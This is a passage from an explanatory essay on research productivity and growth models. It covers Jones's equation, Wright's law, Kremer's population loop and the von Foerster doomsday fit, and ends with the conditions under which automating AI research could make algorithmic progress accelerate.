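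Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, but even if they were a perfect one, these results wouldn't restore Romer's model. In his equation, a researcher's yearly output of ideas rises in proportion to the stock of existing ideas, and in Jones's it also rises, but more slowly, whenever β is below 1. More patents per dollar are therefore evidence against the β of 3.4 for the American economy but are compatible with the 0.2 for chips. In their census data, Fort and colleagues also find the same overall pattern as Bloom and colleagues, with research spending tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

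Businesses have kept increasing their research budgets. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) ask why managers would do this if research productivity was falling 8 to 10 per cent a year. They found that an extra dollar of accumulated research in American manufacturing brought in about twice as much revenue in recent years as in the 1970s. They infer that new products now make rivals' products obsolete sooner.

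That explanation also allows both findings to be true. A firm's revenue includes sales it takes from competitors, so research can become more profitable for each firm without technology as a whole advancing faster. A given percentage improvement is also worth more in a larger market. If the chip market grows a hundredfold, making chips 1 per cent better can be worth a hundred times as much, so a company may be willing to hire 18 times as many people to do it.

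### Whether percentage growth is the right output

A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* called exponential growth an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling had to add another 32 million times the original density. It is hardly surprising that this doubling took about 25 times as many researchers as the first.

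Guzey and colleagues calculate that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity rose 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because the number of transistors was growing 1.16 million times faster with 18 times as many researchers. If each idea instead adds a fixed percentage, the same data give an 18-fold fall. They also object that Bloom and colleagues measure output inconsistently. Bloom and colleagues measured life expectancy in years because it rises linearly, but they measured crop yields in percentages, although those have also risen roughly linearly.

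Bloom and colleagues, whose study appeared in its final form in 2020, accept that ideas have no natural unit and write that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages are the right measure for that question, and linear output growth from exponentially growing effort strengthens the case against Romer. But a β of 0.2 implies that each chip engineer today adds far more transistors than one did in 1971, though the percentage increase is smaller, so the result doesn't mean that engineers now achieve less.

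The figures for the whole economy are open to a different criticism. They measure the output of research by total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Recessions, regulation and much else besides technology affect TFP. Guzey and colleagues note that American TFP fell about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. This is a good reason to distrust the exact value of 3.4 for β, but a weaker reason to doubt that research productivity fell 41-fold over seven decades.

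TFP may not have grown exponentially. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year, and that this amount changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, this additive model outperformed the exponential one in every country with data. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reached the same conclusion for the United States, even when starting from a strong presumption against it. If the pattern continues, living standards will keep rising, but the percentage growth rate of TFP will approach zero.

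Linear and exponential growth are difficult to tell apart over a few decades. American TFP rose by about a third between 1970 and 2019. Halfway through that period, it would have risen 16.5 per cent on a straight line and 15.3 per cent on an exponential curve. A participant in an online forum thread, *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, cites a reanalysis in which exponential curves do better over longer periods. The reanalysis attributes the straight line's recent success to assumptions about random errors. Philippon's account allows larger increments after 1930 than before, so it isn't a single straight line over the centuries.

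Measuring progress by the absolute amount added each year, instead of by percentage growth, makes little difference to the overall result for American research. Research productivity fell 41-fold, with a factor of 23 coming from the rise in effort and only about 1.8 from slower percentage growth. If the absolute amount is the right measure, and it has been constant, productivity still fell 23-fold. Similarly, measuring crop yields in bushels would remove the part of the fall that comes from slower percentage growth, but not the part that comes from hiring more researchers. Of these cases, only chips change from a large fall in research productivity to a large rise.

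Romer eventually accepted the need for diminishing returns. In a 2018 interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, he said his 1990 model predicted that growth would accelerate much too fast as the number of researchers grew, and that Jones was right to add something to offset this.

### Wright's law

Manufacturers often improve a product by making it, whether or not they employ more researchers. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law generalises this. If *X* is the total number of units ever made, the cost of one more unit is

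*c* = *c*₀ *X*^(−*b*)

For a 20 per cent fall per doubling, *b* is about 0.32. Now suppose that cost falls exponentially at a rate *m*. Then

*X*^(−*b*) ∝ e^(−*mt*), and therefore

*X* ∝ e^((*m*/*b*)*t*)

Total production, *X*, must grow exponentially at a rate of *m*/*b*. Yearly production is the rate at which *X* rises, so it must also grow at *m*/*b*. If *b* is 0.32, production must grow about 31 per cent a year for the cost to fall 10 per cent a year.

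A factory with constant output soon gains little from experience. If it makes 1,000 units a year, its unit cost falls to half its first-year level after about 8.6 years, but does not halve again until year 74.

This is Jones's equation in another form. If *A* is the inverse of cost, so that it doubles when cost halves, Wright's law gives d*A*/d*t* = *b* *x* *A*^(1−1/*b*), where *x* is yearly production. Production takes the place of researchers, λ is 1 and β is 1/*b*, or about 3.1 for Wright's aeroplanes. In both equations, *A* grows exponentially only if the input does, and with a constant input it grows as a power of time.

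They also share a weakness as evidence. Any two quantities that change exponentially follow a power law when plotted against each other, whether or not one causes the other. If solar panels became cheaper for reasons unrelated to production while sales happened to grow exponentially, Wright's law would still fit perfectly. Likewise, the calculation for chips would give a β of 0.2 even if the additional researchers had contributed nothing. Cases where an input's growth suddenly sped up, slowed or stopped are much better tests of what it contributes.

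## Exponential trends that stalled and trends that continued

In the mid-2000s, chip makers could no longer make processors faster by raising clock speed, the number of steps a processor carries out per second, but their other ways of making processors faster still worked. Clock speed had grown about 30 per cent a year for 33 years, from about 740,000 steps a second (0.74 megahertz) in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 3.8 billion (3.8 gigahertz) in its fastest Pentium 4 in 2004.

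Smaller transistors made this possible. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained how engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without making the chip hotter. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to

*C* *V*² *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. Suppose engineers cut every dimension by 30 per cent, and the voltage too. *C* falls to 0.7 of its old value and *V*² to 0.49, while *f* can rise 1.4-fold. Each transistor then uses half as much power. Twice as many fit into the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

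This "Dennard scaling" ended because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. By about 2005 it was near one volt, and at much lower voltages too much current would have leaked through switched-off transistors. At a constant voltage, the same shrink doubles the heat per square millimetre, so manufacturers mostly stopped raising clock speeds. The fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, whereas the old trend would have taken them to almost 700.

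Transistors kept shrinking, though, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. The exponential trend in clock speed ended while the one in transistor density continued, so a forecaster's conclusion would have depended on which one they followed. Extra processors help only with work that can be split up, which includes training AI models. The chips that do most of this training run at only about 2 gigahertz but perform many thousands of operations per clock cycle.

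### Limits set by cost

Airliners nearly tripled their cruising speed between 1936 and 1958, from about 330 km/h for the DC-3 to about 900 km/h for the Boeing 707, but today's airliners are no faster. More powerful engines, and finally jets, had made the increase possible. But air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h at cruising height. Concorde carried passengers at twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, so faster airliners were physically possible, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as slower airliners, and its sonic boom largely confined supersonic flight to the oceans. Manufacturers worked on fuel economy instead, and a new airliner uses roughly half as much fuel per passenger as one from the late 1960s.

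Energy use per person in the United States grew about 2 per cent a year from 1949 to 1973, largely because oil and gas were cheap. Oil prices then roughly quadrupled within months. Energy use per person has never risen much above its 1973 level since, and is now roughly a fifth below it, while economic output per person has more than doubled. This is partly because other countries use energy to make goods for Americans, but Americans also produce much more with each unit of energy than they did in 1973.

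In drug research, results did not keep up with growing spending. Thorstad cites figures from Jack Scannell and colleagues, who found that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. The number halved about every nine years. Scannell's group called this "Eroom's law", from "Moore" spelled backwards.

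Thorstad presents the decline as a case of good ideas becoming harder to find, but regulation and competition from older drugs also contributed. Regulators demanded larger and stricter trials from the 1960s onwards. New drugs also have to improve on old ones, which stay effective and become cheap when their patents expire, so a company might be unable to sell a new drug that is only as good as a 1980s bestseller.

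Since about 2010 the trend has reversed, but the recovery has made up only a small part of the earlier fall. American regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 59 in 2018, while research spending grew much more slowly. Genetic evidence helped companies choose more promising targets, and more of the new drugs were for rare diseases, which need smaller trials. Counting approvals gives a drug for a rare disease the same weight as one that helps millions of people, so medical benefit may have recovered less than the number of approvals.

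### How people, ideas and food formed a loop

None of these outputs produced more of its own inputs. Faster airliners, for example, did not create more aircraft engineers. World population is different, because a larger population contains more people who might invent ways to feed an even larger one.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists often assume that a population's growth rate falls as it gets larger, because its members compete for food. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering, suggested that people might do better in larger numbers because they can communicate and cooperate. They let the growth rate rise with the population *N*:

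d*N*/d*t* = *a* *N*^(1+1/*k*)

The solution is

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

In the best fit, *k* was 0.99, *K* was 179 billion and *t*₀ fell late in 2026, give or take 5.5 years. Because *k* is almost 1, the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until *t*₀. The population doubles each time the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This singular growth matched the historical estimates with a typical error of 7 per cent.

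The paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), explains that the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The table compares the formula with what happened.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
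| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| July 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The last population figure is a United Nations estimate reported in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026). The formula worked well for three decades, and if anything its estimates were too low. A forecaster who checked it in 1990 would have had little reason to reject it.

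The engineers had a curve but no detailed explanation for it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, provided one by combining two familiar ideas. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. If *A* is the level of technology, *p* is the population and land is fixed, income per person is

*y* = *A* / *p*^(1−α)

Here 1−α is land's share of output, which Kremer puts at no more than about a third. More people on the same land means less income for each of them, so population grows until income falls back to the level at which births just replace deaths. With land's share at a third, doubling *A* eventually supports eight times as many people. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes the same pattern in economic history. For thousands of years technology advanced and population grew a great deal, but living standards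 hardly rose.

Kremer's second idea is that more people have more ideas. Suppose each person has the same chance of inventing something. An invention costs the same however many people use it, so a larger population gets more new technology without having to pay more for each invention. In the simplest version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Because technology limits population, the growth rate of population is then proportional to population too:

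(d*p*/d*t*)/*p* = *g* *p* / (1−α)

where *g* is the research productivity of one person. This is the 1960 equation with *k* equal to 1.

The simplest version uses Romer's assumption that ideas do not get harder to find, but the loop can accelerate without it. Suppose β is 1, which means that doubling technology makes the next proportional gain twice as hard. Doubling technology also supports a population eight times as large. If λ is 1, research effort is also eight times as large, so technology grows four times as fast. In general, Kremer's loop accelerates whenever λ/β is greater than 1−α. Diminishing returns slow the loop, but they stop the acceleration only if they cancel the effect of population growth.

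### How well the evidence supports Kremer

Kremer compared population size with later population growth over 37 periods, starting a million years ago. Each additional billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher.

| Date | Population (millions) | Actual growth to the next date (% a year) | Growth at 0.52% per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
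| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The fit is impressive for such a simple rule, but the early numbers come from archaeology and involve a lot of guesswork. A few recent observations also strongly influence the result, since population was tiny for most of the record. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, the slope barely changed, but population explained 62 per cent of the variation in growth instead of 92 per cent. Growth also stalled for long periods, such as between 1200 and 1400, when the Mongol invasions and the Black Death kept world population from growing.

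Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact, because a correlation over time cannot show that population caused the faster growth. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World. Larger regions would have started with more people, so they should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas came second with 0.36, and Australia had about 0.03. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs, bone tools and other technologies found on the Australian mainland, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

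If size made no difference, the five regions would have fallen into this order by chance once in 120 times. But larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain much of the pattern. Kremer's equation fits the exact numbers less well. After he adjusted it to match the Old World, it gave the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated population density. The comparison makes it more believable that population affected technology, but it hardly establishes how strong the effect was.

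### Why the loop broke

Kremer's simplest model assumes that population adjusts to better technology at once, but real populations can grow only as fast as people have children. As technological progress sped up, population lagged behind and income per person rose. Kremer's fuller model includes the demographic transition, in which people have fewer children as they get richer. In that model, population growth slows without overpopulation or environmental collapse, while technology keeps advancing.

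The 1960 formula would have failed anyway, because it required the population to grow faster than people can reproduce. It implied growth of 4 per cent a year by about 2002 and 14 per cent by 2020. Large countries have rarely exceeded 4 per cent through births alone.

Falling fertility ended the accelerating growth of the world's population. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s and that the birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960. That is almost exactly the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had called for. They thought it would take a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", and mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Some governments, above all China's, did use coercion, but birth rates also fell in countries that did not. Food did not run out either, and the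 average supply per person has risen by about a third since the early 1960s.

Demographers still disagree about why fertility fell so far. Kremer pointed to research linking smaller families to better education and to higher wages, which increase the income parents give up when they spend time on children. In a summary that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick find that fertility has lately fallen mainly outside the rich countries, and mainly among women with less money and schooling. They argue that none of the usual explanations can account for this. Rising income may therefore have started the decline but not be the main reason it has continued.

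Some researchers think humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself. Standard estimates of global fertility are slightly higher than theirs. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three, between 2.2 and 2.29 births per woman. In countries with low mortality, a little over 2.1 is enough to replace a generation. Population will still grow for some time because so many people are now of childbearing age. The United Nations expects it to peak in the 2080s, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*.

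Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 per cent. A power law fitted to the data since 10,000 BC would reach infinity by 2047. But growth fell from more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s, so world output has been moving away from that curve for half a century.

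Davidson dates the break in the loop to about 1880, eighty years before population growth peaked. Fertility began to fall then in the richest countries, which did most of the world's research, so higher output there no longer produced many more people. But population growth elsewhere kept speeding up until the 1960s, largely because medicine and sanitation reduced death rates. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2 per cent a year. Those economies kept adding researchers by educating more people and putting a larger share of them into research. That share cannot rise forever, and Davidson expects growth to slow as the supply of new researchers does.

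The loop broke because more food no longer led to more people, although people continued to have ideas and those ideas continued to increase the food supply. Thorstad uses the case to warn against assuming that a period of accelerating growth will last, and he points out that the twentieth century's sharp acceleration will end with a relatively modest effect on total population. That is a good reason not to take a singular date literally. But over the longer period from 10,000 BC to 1960, population grew about 750-fold and its yearly growth rate rose about 450-fold. An intelligence explosion that broke down after a comparable acceleration would still have transformed the world.

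### New techniques that replaced old ones

Many long exponential trends are a series of shorter ones. A new technique often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as engineers use up its potential, so its performance over time follows an S-curve. If a better technique is ready when the old one flattens out, the overall trend can continue.

For the overall trend to stay exponential, new techniques have to keep arriving at regular intervals. Suppose each one improves performance tenfold before it is exhausted. If each lasts five years, performance rises ten-million-fold in 35 years. If instead the first lasts five years, the second ten and the third twenty, performance rises only a thousandfold over the same period. When the durations keep doubling like this, performance grows as a power of time, as in Jones's equation with a constant research staff.

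Transistor density is the most successful example of a trend that continued. Intel's 1971 microprocessor had 2,300 transistors, and the largest chips now have more than 100 billion. In 2007, manufacturers changed the material of the insulating layer inside transistors, which had become so thin that current leaked through it. A few years later they replaced flat transistors with ones built on upright fins, which control the current better. By 2019 they were printing some of the smallest features with extreme ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is less than a tenth that of the light they had used before.

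These changes kept density rising, but at a growing cost. A leading chip factory now costs around $20 billion, and a single machine for printing with extreme ultraviolet light costs well over $100 million. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but only three still try to. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort also grew 18-fold. Even so, density now takes longer than two years to double. Engineers have overcome one physical obstacle after another in this period, but not with constant inputs.

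The price of DNA sequencing fell even faster, but much less smoothly. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007, $10,000 by mid-2011 and $500 by 2022. Most of the proportional fall took place in the less than four years between late 2007 and mid-2011, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once instead of a few dozen or a few hundred. An exponential fitted to the years before the switch would have predicted far too high a price for 2011, while extending the trend of the next four years would have greatly overestimated how much prices would fall in the following decade.

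The falling price of DNA sequencing did not quickly make drug research cheap. By 2010, sequencing a genome cost less than a thousandth of what it had in 2001, yet the number of new drugs per research dollar was still near its lowest point. Companies still had to work out what the genes did, find a molecule with the right effect and test it on patients for years. Cheaper sequencing helped produce genetic evidence that companies used to choose better targets, but the benefit took years to appear and was small compared with the fall in price.

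These cases are all famous, so they can't show how often exponential trends stall. A pessimist could add spacecraft speeds to the list, and an optimist could add the price of solar panels. These cases are also weak evidence of how far a technology could go if it did its own research. Chips came closest to doing so, because engineers have long used computers to design new chips, but the industry still needed many more engineers.

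Population growth supplied more researchers, but each generation took decades to grow up and was born no more capable than the last. Davidson argues that AI could restore the broken link between output and the number of researchers. Greater output would pay for more AI systems, which would have more ideas and raise output again. Copying software takes far less time than raising a child and doesn't depend on people wanting larger families, but each additional copy still needs a chip to run on.

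## When AI supplies the research effort: the condition for acceleration

Better farming increased the number of researchers by feeding more people. Better AI software could do so by running more AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose AI can do all the work of AI research as well as people can. The research workforce *L* in Jones's equation is then the computing power that runs it, *C*, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, *A*:

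*L* = *C* *A*

Substituting this into Jones's equation, d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β), gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

*g* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

A rise in efficiency now speeds growth up by adding AI researchers, with strength λ, and slows it down by using up the easier ideas, with strength β. If computing power is constant, growth accelerates when the return to research, *r* = λ/β, is above 1, and is exponential when *r* equals 1. When *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls, though efficiency keeps rising.

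Doubling the number of chips multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ at every level of efficiency, but it can't turn a slowing process into an accelerating one, because *C* does not appear in the condition for acceleration.

Kremer's population loop could accelerate with any *r* above about a third, because doubling technology eventually supported eight times as many people. Doubling the efficiency of AI only doubles the number of AI researchers, so *r* has to be above 1 for growth to accelerate.

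*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains the same derivation but uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. This exponent and the return to research, λ/β, both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values generally differ. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the return to research is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with an example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers, which two researchers write in 3 months, and the one after that takes 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If the work instead grows by half each time, from 2 papers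 to 3 to 4.5, ideas still get harder to find, but progress speeds up. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and the infinite series of doublings would fit into eight months.

The equation uses one *A* for two kinds of efficiency. The number of AI researchers a chip can run depends on how much computation it takes to use a trained model, while most estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure how much it takes to train one. Forethought expects the two to improve at roughly similar rates in language models. If they did not, a high return measured on training could be of little use for estimating the size of the AI workforce.

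Economists can estimate *r* before AI does any research by itself. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test, which is whether algorithms have improved faster than their research inputs have grown. Chips would have passed this test easily if denser chips could have replaced the engineers who designed them, but the American economy as a whole would have failed it. Some published estimates of *r* for AI software are above 1 and others are below it.

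### Two worked cases

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, that factor is 0.87, so if the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about 5.2. With β at 0.8, the factor is 1.15 and the second doubling takes about 6.9 months.

| Months taken by | *r* = 1.5 (β = 0.4) | Constant growth rate | *r* = 0.75 (β = 0.8) |
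|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 2nd doubling | 5.2 | 6 | 6.9 |
| 5th doubling | 3.4 | 6 | 10.4 |
| 10th doubling | 1.7 | 6 | 20.9 |
| All ten | 35 | 60 | 121 |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold. In the first case, growth is singular, and the equation would reach infinity after about 46 months.

In the second case, *r* is below 1, so the loop can't keep speeding itself up, but it still has a large effect. If the research workforce stayed constant instead of growing with efficiency, the same ten doublings would take about 170 years rather than ten years at a β of 0.8, and more than 23 years rather than three at a β of 0.4.

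The starting pace matters too. Forethought suggests that a large AI workforce might shorten the first doubling to about a month. With an *r* of 0.7 and λ at 1, each later doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the last, but the first five would still take only about 300 days and produce a 32-fold gain. People trying to prepare for new AI systems could find that year harder than the early years of a slow acceleration.

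The ratio of λ to β, *r*, determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If λ is 1 and β is two-thirds, *r* is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take 26 months instead of 35.

### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues generalise the condition to cover more than one route from better algorithms to faster research. They draw each influence as an arrow with an elasticity, and multiply the elasticities along a loop to find its strength. They then add up the strengths of all the loops that lead from efficiency back to the rate at which it improves, and compare the total with 1.

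In the first worked case there are two loops.

- Existing algorithms affect how easily researchers find new ones. This loop has an elasticity of 1 − β, or 0.6.
- Better algorithms supply more AI labour, with an elasticity of 1, and more labour produces more improvements, with an elasticity of 0.6. The product is 0.6.

The total is 1.2, so a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the amount added each year by 1.2 per cent, and growth accelerates. In the second case the total is only 0.8 (0.2 + 0.6).

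This method lets the elasticities change over time. That makes it more realistic than a fixed *r*, but it also means that a total above 1 today may not stay above 1 next year.

It also explains why Cunningham and colleagues say a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent. They take *r* to be about 1, so each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to keep growth from slowing. Historically, doubling the compute behind a model has raised its score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. Gains of around 15 per cent per point, compounded over 4.5 points, come close to a doubling. They estimate that the actual gain is 9 per cent per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold.

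Cunningham and colleagues got that 9 per cent by taking Anthropic engineers' own estimate that AI had made them four times as productive and spreading it over a 16-point rise in capability. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. But averaging over 16 points also hides any recent increase in the gain per point, and the latest points are the ones that matter for what happens next.

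Better AI can also create a feedback loop through money and hardware, for example by earning revenue that buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derived a general condition for explosive growth in networks of research fields and economic sectors. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of work elsewhere produces singular growth within six years. This result depends on the wider economy as well as on software.

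Loops can also cross from one company to another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold, in which AI progress amplifies itself if each gain in research ability leads to more than one further gain of the same size, as with the neutrons in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. Suppose that each gain at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further gain at the same company and, through publications and shared tools, 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but across both companies each gain leads to 1.1 further gains. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

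### When AI does only part of the work

If people still do some of the research, more AI labour adds less to total research effort than it would if AI did all of it. A company that spends its budget efficiently will spend on each input roughly in proportion to how much an extra 1 per cent of that input adds to research effort. So if AI labour accounts for half of research spending, 1 per cent more AI labour raises research effort by about half a per cent.

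In the first worked case, this lowers the AI-labour loop from 0.6 to 0.3. The total falls from 1.2 to 0.9, so growth slows instead of accelerating, and ten doublings take 84 months instead of 35. More generally, if AI contributes a constant share *s* of research effort, growth accelerates only if *r* exceeds 1/*s*. If AI contributes half the effort, *r* must be above 2.

The share is unlikely to stay constant. If human and AI tasks are complements, abundant AI labour makes the tasks people still have to do more important. Suppose people must do a tenth of the tasks, and no amount of work on the others can make up for a shortage there. The company can move all its staff onto that tenth, which gives those tasks ten times as many people as before. Research effort can then rise tenfold, but no further, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating more tasks raises this ceiling, which is why Davidson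 and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

Burtsev uses "operational closure" to mean the fraction of a potential gain that survives testing, review and training and ends up in a better AI system. If AI systems propose twice as many good ideas but their reviewers can check only a few more, most of the gain is lost. If 60 per cent of each gain gets through, a loop's strength falls from 1.5 to 0.9. But human involvement isn't always the weak point, because a laboratory whose staff check AI work quickly could have higher closure than a fully autonomous one whose output mostly fails when tested. The amount of work AI does without supervision is therefore a poor measure of how much faster the next system arrives.

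Progress can also be uneven within the software. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only the second.

| Efficiency of second step | Total computation | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.33 |
| 10 | 55% | 1.82 |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 2 |

The first doubling of the second step's efficiency raises overall efficiency by a third. Once that step is a hundred times as efficient as it was at the start, further improvements to it can raise overall efficiency by at most 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. The acceleration may be real, but it ends unless AI also starts to improve the other step.

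A component may also be close to its limit. If a program keeps a chip busy only half the time, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, as with making a trained model run faster. Testing a new model design takes far more. A forecaster who extrapolated from rapid gains in the first kind of work to all of AI research would probably be wrong.

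### More copies and smarter researchers

The analysis so far assumes that two AI researchers are exactly twice as productive as one, apart from duplicated work. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this assumption implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the students can't come up with the right idea, it's hard to see how hiring more of them would help, and the same may be true of copies of a mediocre AI.

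Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on the tasks that AI can already do. The tasks are complements, and computing power and human staff stay constant. Growth then accelerates only if both of these conditions hold:

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

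- η (eta) is the percentage rise in work per unit of computing power when technology improves by 1 per cent.
- μ (mu) is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do, for the same improvement.
- σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on some tasks makes up for less on others. At 0 it doesn't help at all, and closer to 1 it helps a great deal.

If η is 1, the first condition is the old one, *r* above 1, applied to the efficiency of running AI systems rather than training them. The second condition is new and requires the remaining human tasks to shrink fast enough that they don't hold back everything else.

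Neither kind of progress can replace the other. If AI can do 90 per cent of tasks and that share never grows, unlimited efficiency raises research effort only tenfold when σ is 0, as in the earlier example. When σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370 times the original effort. Ideas keep getting harder to find after research effort reaches its limit.

Now suppose that capability improves but efficiency doesn't. If the company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers, teaching AI new tasks only spreads the same 1,000 across more tasks. Total effort can never exceed 1,000 plus the human staff. With a workforce of constant size, growth eventually slows, as in Jones's original equation.

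With σ at 0.61, the second condition requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to cut the human-only share by about a quarter, for example from 40 per cent to 30. Tadepalli estimates that recent progress has been much faster than that, while efficiency has improved only about as fast as the first condition requires. If so, the cost of running AI researchers is a more likely obstacle than tasks they can't do.

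This answers only part of the objection about the students. Within each task, Tadepalli still treats excellent work as equal to a larger amount of adequate work. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a cheaper way of doing that task, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. The model also assumes that people always keep some tasks. If AI took over all of them, the outcome would depend only on the first condition.

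The objection could also favour faster progress. If no number of weaker researchers can equal a much better one, then a smarter AI could be worth more than any number of additional copies. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the simple equation as a model of a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. Forethought argues that new abilities have made AI more useful than lower running costs have. It includes them in *r* by counting an improvement as a doubling if it adds as much intellectual output as doubling the number of copies would. This definition is consistent, but nobody has a reliable way to measure such improvements, especially for work that no number of copies of the older system could do.

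The two works also use the same words differently. If a model writes better code at the same cost, Forethought calls that a capability improvement and Tadepalli calls it an efficiency improvement. Anyone who compared their estimates without allowing for this would put a large part of AI progress in the wrong category.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

An AI system could become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so only they affect whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates.

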